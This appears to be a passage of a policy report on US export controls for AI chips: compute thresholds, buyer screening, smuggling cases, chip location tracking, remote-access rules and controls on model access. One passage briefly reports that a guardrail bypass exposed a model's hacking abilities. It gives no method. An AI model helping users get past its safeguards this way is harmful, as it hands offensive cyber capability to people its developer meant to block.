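Even so, the second premise holds up better than its critics suggest when judged by the number of products covered. A phone chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, far below any of the limits, and the chips in cars and washing machines are much slower still. The controls have grown most in the number of countries, companies and activities they cover, and this growth has brought compliance costs to firms that have never sold anything to a military.

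### Allies, algorithms and the value of a lead

The third premise holds better for finished chips than for what goes into them. Nvidia and AMD are American, and the foreign direct product rule applies to TSMC, so Washington can restrict their chips largely by itself. In 2022 BIS described its chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export-control group adopted one. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines depend much more on allies. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the Entity List in December 2024 to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns about 45% of its revenue in China.

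One objection to the fourth premise is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit that blocks a capability today may not block it in a few years. Suppose training a certain model takes 10,000 H100s, which have about the same combined TPP as 67,000 H20s. If better algorithms halve the required compute every year, about 8,400 H20s would be enough after three years.

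Critics of export controls often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that restrictions encourage ingenuity. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, and its engineers reorganised the work to make up for the slow links between them. But the H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the case also supports the view that the 2022 limits were too loose. It is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with H20s alone.

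Better algorithms also help the country with more chips, since it can use the compute it saves to train a stronger model. How much export limits can achieve as algorithms improve depends on the danger officials have in mind. If they fear a model that can help design a particular weapon, export limits can only delay a rival, because the capability required stays the same while the compute needed to reach it falls. If they fear that a rival's AI will be better than their own, a lasting advantage in compute can preserve their lead.

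Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in the United States and continental Europe, and conclude that investing in new technology is a better way to stay ahead. A country can do both, however, and supporters of chip controls need only a lead that lasts long enough to matter. Such a lead is easier to achieve if AI is improving quickly, but the controls are harder to justify if military uses take decades to develop.

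## Screening buyers by country, ownership and end use

American export rules use performance limits to identify the chips that concern the government. Because an H100 is equally fast in Tokyo and Beijing, the rules also depend on the buyer. Exporters can screen buyers by asking where the chip is going, who owns the company receiving it, and what that company will do with it, though each question leaves gaps.

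| Screen | What the exporter checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The country that will receive the chip | A buyer there who passes the chip on, or who works for someone elsewhere |
| Ownership | Who owns the buyer, and whether the government restricts those owners | Influence without a large stake, and owners the government hasn't identified |
| End use | What the buyer or its customers will do with the chip | False answers, and uses that change after delivery |

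A buyer's country is the easiest thing to check, but it doesn't distinguish a university from a weapons laboratory in the same country. Asking about end use could, but the seller has to rely largely on what the buyer says. US law gives sellers a reason to look harder. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that the law treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it.

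The chip rules already combine these screens. Since October 2023, a company anywhere in the world has needed a licence for restricted AI chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The requirement covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, but not a Malaysian company that merely has Chinese customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest attempt at a country screen was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in.

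| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Middle | About 120 others, including India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap of roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

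A middle-tier buyer could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance. Cloud companies from the top tier could build bigger data centres in the middle tier if they met security standards. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries. It set the caps so low because it also wanted the largest AI projects to stay in the United States and close allies. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI alone was using more than 30 times a middle-tier country's allowance at the end of 2025.

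A cap on the number of chips sold to a country limits the damage when other screens fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the chips sold to a country end up in China. If the country's buyers want 400,000 chips, 20,000 would reach China without a cap, and 2,500 would with a cap of 50,000. The cap would also keep 332,500 chips from buyers who would have obeyed the rules.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, argued that the rule would weaken American firms and give markets to their competitors. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards but drop the caps on friendly countries. Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to lower the amount that middle-tier buyers could import without a licence.

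Governments in the middle tier complained too. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle, although the EU is a single market. Poland, a NATO ally that borders Ukraine, objected to being ranked below Germany. The European Commission said that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 through a new rule that also added licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

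### The Entity List and the 50% rule

The Entity List screens buyers by name instead of by country. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* explains that the US government first published the list in 1997 to flag organisations that might help spread weapons of mass destruction. It now covers anyone the government considers a threat to US security or foreign policy interests. BIS will probably refuse a licence to supply a listed company.

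A list of names works badly against corporate groups, because a legally separate subsidiary did not inherit its parent's listing. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers a buyer that is 30% owned by one listed company and 20% owned by another. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, the rule covers C, although the listed company's indirect share of C is only 30%.

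The rule depends on ownership, not control. It would not automatically apply to a buyer even if a listed company owned 49% of it and chose most of its board. American companies are exempt, including those that listed parties own outright.

The 50% rule would give exporters much more work, because no government list would name every restricted company. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a buyer, but not how much, would have to find out or apply for a licence. If several listed parties own a company, the strictest restrictions would apply, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule would cover exporters of any controlled product, not just chips.

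The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. China suspended its October rare-earth restrictions in return. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

The United States has therefore accepted a weaker defence against capability transfer in return for less risk from its own dependence on China. This may be worthwhile, since a shortage of magnets would hurt many American factories. But it gives China influence over how closely the United States screens Chinese companies' affiliates.

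### How many chips have reached China

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The government values the alleged shipments at billions of dollars. In one case, prosecutors accuse people linked to Supermicro of arranging to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026).

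Guilty pleas are stronger evidence of smuggling than charges, which may not lead to convictions. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, together they had the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 935,000 H20s.

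Investigators can trace far fewer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit research group C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian routes in trade from 2022 to 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 450 chips. The real number must be higher, because smugglers try to leave no records, but any figure in the hundreds of thousands rests mostly on inference.

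Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people had smuggled computers containing the company's chips into China. He said the smuggling happened several sales later, through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. Even if he is right, his account shows a limit of screening at the point of sale, since a chip company may know very little about the final user of its chips.

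### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Straits Times. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang), who was running the company. The Justice Department later took over the investigation.

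None of the three screens gave a clear reason to stop the sales:

- **Destination:** Singapore and Malaysia did not need licences for these chips until November 2026.
- **Ownership:** Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. A unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security. But a lender is not an owner, so the loan would not have triggered the 50% rule.
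- **End use:** Alibaba was reportedly Megaspeed's largest customer. Renting computing power to a Chinese company from a data centre abroad was generally legal at the time.

Moving the chips themselves to China without a licence would have been illegal. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had allegedly helped bring around $2 billion worth of chips into China. It later reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving chips for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments.

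Megaspeed says it has obeyed the law. Nvidia's 2025 review found no evidence of diversion, and Huang testified that the company still had no proof but was investigating. The American and Singaporean investigations continue, and Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported chips that Speedmatrix imported. Companies have needed a Malaysian permit for such exports since July 2025, and the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one, as Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports.

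The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and the US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her but said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information.

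Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. Its board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The scandal probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because investors were also selling other AI companies' shares.

Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. Lawmakers thought it should have acted much sooner. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared the company's controls to those of a video game chip maker after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel.

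The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November, its first additions since October 2025. They include the Alibaba unit that lent the money, and Alibaba says that unit never diverted chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December.

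Chris McGuire, a former export-control official in the Biden administration, argues that Megaspeed's listing will do almost nothing to stop it from getting chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the listing lacks the footnote 4 designation, which extends US law to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that another version of the foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap would matter mainly for weaker chips.

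### Checking where a chip is

A seller could test a buyer's promises after delivery by checking a chip's location. One method starts with a trusted server at a known place, which sends the chip a message. The chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

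maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × response time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, since a slow reply may only mean a congested network. It works poorly near borders, where readings from two countries can look the same. If a chip doesn't reply at all, it may be broken, switched off or in the wrong place, so someone has to check in person. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes, knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it.

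Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers install on their servers. It estimates location from network delays and data about the chips, and sends its readings to a service that Nvidia runs. It can also verify cryptographically that Blackwell and newer chips are genuine. It cannot do this for the generation that includes the H100 and H200, so the check is weaker for many of the chips already smuggled.

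Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring where its AI chips are running, was voluntary when the company introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of those in use, and Nvidia has not said how it will punish customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

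Customers have reason to be wary of Fleet Intelligence because it gives Nvidia, an American company, data about their machines, which Nvidia intends to use to help with BIS inspections. Some buyers also fear that a tracking system could be used to disable their chips remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia has published the code for the part that customers install so that they can inspect it.

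Leaving out an off switch makes the system easier to trust, but a regulator that learns a chip has gone to the wrong country can't stop anyone from using it there. The regulator can still find out which customer lost the chip and refuse to let that customer buy more.

### Three bills in Congress

Supporters of tighter screening have put three bills before Congress, and hope to pass them as part of the annual defence bill.

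| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and gives Congress a say |
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on whether exported AI chips have gone where they shouldn't |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and lets Washington act if they don't |

The original U.S. House version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for sales to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The department would have to certify that the buyer would not support the country's military, intelligence or surveillance. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

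The original bill also covers a broader range of chips than BIS does. It includes any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The H20, which the 2023 limits allowed, has about 4,000.

One exemption, which resembles part of the AI Diffusion Rule, would let "trusted" American companies send chips without a licence to data centres they own and control in countries that are not of concern. These companies would have to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States. Investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of each company, a much stricter ownership test than the 50% rule.

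Lawmakers have since revised the bill, and accounts of the new version differ. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that it would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips. Both say it would also restrict remote access.

The Chip Security Act leaves the government some choice in how to track exported chips. A June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would accept on-site audits, declarations by reliable companies that every chip is accounted for, or location checks by a trusted server. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the final rules. It could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and it could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign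 competitors. The bill does not direct it to require off switches or changes to hardware.

Under the MATCH Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then extend American controls to their companies. A late change to the bill would let ASML and others maintain restricted machines already in China with US permission, which an earlier version would have banned. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

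By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Eastland. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law if Trump signs this one.

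Nvidia and AMD had lobbied against parts of the package. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, they argued that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cause American firms to lose a large market. In November the administration was giving lawmakers technical advice and had proposed wording on overseas data centres, but it had not endorsed the bills.

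Much of the argument is about whether Congress or the executive branch should set the restrictions. BIS could drop the AI Diffusion Rule and suspend the 50% rule because it had written both. Supporters of the bills want restrictions that a president can't trade away in a negotiation. But the United States offered China a suspension in exchange for rare earths, and it would have less to offer if Congress wrote more of the restrictions into law.

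## Controlling computing power and models used from abroad

Alibaba could rent Megaspeed's Nvidia chips and use them over a network without bringing any of them into China. Until November 2026, US export law did not seem to apply to such rentals. BIS then extended its rules to cover these rentals, five months after the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two American AI models.

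### Why renting escaped the controls

US export law applies when someone sends goods, software or technical information to another country or to a foreign person. A cloud company keeps its chips and sells time on them, so its customers receive none of these things. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS guidance that such a company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That had been the US position for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

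The position mattered much more once BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese AI company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. The October 2023 licence requirement for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China did not explicitly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

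For training models, renting chips abroad is a close substitute for importing them. If a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for three months, it can download the trained model and run it at home. BIS worries about models that help design weapons or carry out cyber-espionage, and the location of the chips used for training makes little difference to those risks.

Renting out chips leaves the seller's side with more control than selling them. A cloud provider can cut off a customer overnight, but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. The rent also goes to companies outside China, and Chinese customers who rely on foreign data centres have less reason to buy from Huawei. A government that mainly fears a future war might therefore prefer renting to smuggling. But cutting off a customer can't take back a model the customer has already trained, so this argument is stronger for customers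 who rent chips to run models day after day.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it by November. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which suggests to WilmerHale that BIS thought it needed a new law, but the agency went ahead without one.

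### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

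BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre reaches the limit with about 750 H100s or 333 Blackwell B200s. Four racks of 72 Blackwells stay under the limit, but a fifth would exceed it. Analysts estimate that four such racks cost between $10 million and $14 million, a small order for a cloud company. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

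At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which BIS proposed in 2025 to start controlling models, would take a little over four years of continuous operation. The limit is therefore far too low for the largest training runs, but it leaves room to train smaller models or run finished ones.

### Whose use counts

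The limit applies to customers headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Holland & Knight adds that BIS counts access by customers from elsewhere if they are training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it.

These invented cases show how the tests combine:

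| Arrangement | Does the data centre test require a licence? |
|---|---|
| 500 H100s in Germany, rented to a Chinese company | No, the total is 7.9 million TPP |
| 1,000 H100s in Germany, rented to the Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the parent is Chinese |
| 500 H100s in Germany and 500 in Norway, run as one pool for a Chinese company | Yes, because BIS adds linked sites together |
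| 1,000 H100s in Germany, rented to a Swiss start-up that is training a model for a Chinese company | Yes, because the access is "for" the Chinese company |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia, rented to a Chinese company | No, because nobody has exported the chips |

The Virginia case looks odd given the rule's purpose. BIS regulates the movement of chips to and within foreign countries, which excludes chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address this directly, since it covers foreigners' use of computing power located in the United States.

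Linked data centres are separate sites, connected by cable or software, that share resources and balance their work "as a unified whole". Without this part of the rule, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and so would probably count as linked. It would work better for answering users' questions, which separate copies of a model can do independently.

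### Duties after delivery

Export controls traditionally apply at the time of sale. The new rule also covers a data centre that buys its chips legally and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the same country, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Sellers must warn their customers about this, according to the National Law Review (2026).

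BIS also expects a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's own checks on who is renting its computing power, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This gives sellers a reason to find out who the renters are, but it also affects honest operators whose contracts give them no right to ask for such information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that many existing contracts may lack this right.

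Data centres that were already renting significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any company that will need newer Nvidia chips.

BIS also said that some past rentals had been illegal. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as already covering chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the compute. It advised violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators have a strong counterargument, since they could reasonably have relied on the earlier guidance on cloud computing. If a court accepted BIS's reading,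 though, the legality of some deals like Megaspeed's would depend on how much of the capacity one Chinese customer had used.

### Recommendation systems, six countries and foundries

BIS exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content for an online shop or social network. The operator has to report the arrangement, and software that generates new content does not qualify. The exemption allows a large commercial use that BIS considers harmless, but its limits are hard to enforce because the same chips can train a language model when they are not ranking content.

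The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. It exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is American if the supplier files monthly reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Southeast Asia. The data centre test has no such exemption, so an American-owned site in Malaysia can't rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without permission.

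Holland & Knight reports that sales to a sixth destination, the United Arab Emirates, need a licence unless BIS has already approved every company involved. In July the United States had moved the UAE into A:5, a group of its most trusted trading partners, but four months later that status was no longer enough to import AI chips freely. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, notes that the UAE was the first Arab country to receive A:5 status.

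Chinese companies can also obtain compute by designing their own chips and having a foreign foundry make them. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to show this, using approved designers, approved packaging firms or designers that meet set criteria. The November rule closes some of these routes to designers from China, other restricted countries and the five newly licensed countries. A foundry such as TSMC now has to check where each design customer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

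This also affects designers in friendly countries. Israeli companies, for example, cannot meet the criteria for an "authorized" designer and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight. The firm expects immediate disruption for companies without that approval.

### First reactions

Beijing has so far only threatened to respond. Malaysia had begun tightening its own oversight before the rule came out. Its trade minister said in early November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Such cooperation may help Malaysian buyers get licences, since BIS will weigh how well each country enforces its own controls. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower trade status for countries that tolerate evasion.

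Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds should help with the five-country licences, which depend on where a chip is. But the data centre test depends on who is using the chip, so Nvidia still needs its customers' records.

Lawyers have focused on whether BIS can enforce these controls. Its legal power over a foreign company that rents out chips is uncertain, and WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS also has to rely on sellers to question thousands of customers. It still has considerable practical power, because a foreign operator can't easily replace Nvidia, even if it never appears in an American court. Washington can therefore govern the operator's customers through the same chokepoint it uses to govern TSMC's.

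### Controls on models

A company in Kenya or France can use an American model without renting chips. The developer runs the model on its own or a cloud company's servers and sends back answers. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model independently, and the developer can't take the copy back.

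The US government first tried to control model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of "closed" models (those with weights their developers keep private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule deleted it. Meanwhile, foreigners could use the same models over the internet.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further by sending Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, an "is-informed" letter (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). BIS uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working legally in the United States.

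The trigger was reportedly a way around the models' safety guardrails that let users access the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Companies that used the models through other firms' cloud platforms also lost access.

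A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos, the more specialised model. On 1 July, after 19 days without access, foreigners regained the use of Fable, which had far more users, with tighter guardrails.

Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called the June measure the first use of export controls against access to a running model. It was hard to reconcile with BIS's guidance on cloud services, as was the November rule. In June a French engineer needed a licence to use a model running in the United States, yet in November a Chinese company could still rent chips there without triggering the new data centre rule.

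The directive responded to a real danger, and a government that believes a model can break into critical systems may not have time to consult. But the controls did not distinguish allies from rivals. Allies received no notice and at first no exemption, and the department had published no criteria they could use to judge the risk of it happening again. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Later that month, an executive order set up a standing process for the government to review the most advanced models before release.

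Woodward and Rogoyski compare control over computing power and models used from abroad with US control of satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service. Europe, though a US ally, responded by paying for its own system, Galileo. The two cases differ because Europe could afford to copy GPS.

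### What middle powers can afford

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern a technology without another state's permission. Politicians have used the term to mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore look at what a state controls at each layer of AI and what that control costs. The table uses their estimates and, for chips, adds the 2020 price of a leading-edge fab.

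| Layer | What control involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Laws on the data that trains and passes through AI systems, with power to audit them | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Inference (running a trained model) | Domestic data centres running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting a model | Further training of an open-weight model in national languages or for local needs | Under $10 million a model |
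| Training at the frontier | Building models as good as the world's best | $1 billion to $3 billion a model by late 2027, and rising |
| Chips | Designing and making advanced processors | More than $10 billion for one fab |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at 8 bits each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so 20 H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold one copy. A government would need more chips for working memory and many more to serve a whole country, but a single ministry might manage with a few dozen. Frontier training in 2026 takes a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

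The cost of the final training run for the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, keeping up would cost 12 times as much in two years. But better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of ability roughly every eight months, so matching today's best model in two years would take about an eighth of the compute. A determined state can build a model as capable as last year's best, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states should not try to compete at the frontier.

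An older model is enough for a lot of defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, but it may not be enough against an attacker using the best model. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap in ordinary use is probably smaller.

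A national inference centre is insurance against a cut-off, like a spare fab. With invented numbers, a centre that costs $20 million a year would be worth having if the yearly chance of losing foreign models for a long period were 5% and the centre would prevent more than $400 million in losses when that happened. The June episode is weak evidence for a probability that high, because it affected one developer for 19 days and customers could turn to its competitors. A directive covering several developers would do much more damage, but American companies have a strong reason to lobby against one because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

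### What governments are building

The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Europe would have to import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 current chips at one American site.

The Gulf states have moved closer to the AI frontier by spending heavily. The UAE, which develops its own open-weight Falcon models, has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and agreed a plan with the United States for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on similar terms.

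India spends much less on reaching the frontier and concentrates on applying AI. Its government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, for use in health and education. Britain has developed expertise in testing models, and its AI Security Institute took part in the Kimi K3 assessment. This expertise lets a government judge the models it depends on but doesn't prevent a foreign supplier from withdrawing them.

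About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that stops renting from an American cloud company and fills its own data centre with Nvidia chips gains control over its data but still needs American permission to expand, as the UAE found in November.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against losing access, because no government can switch off a copy that someone else already holds. But governments can restrict future releases. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open-weight models in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were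 arguing the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, along with enough chips to run them, instead of relying on downloading them later.

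## Trusted suppliers, home production and what they cost

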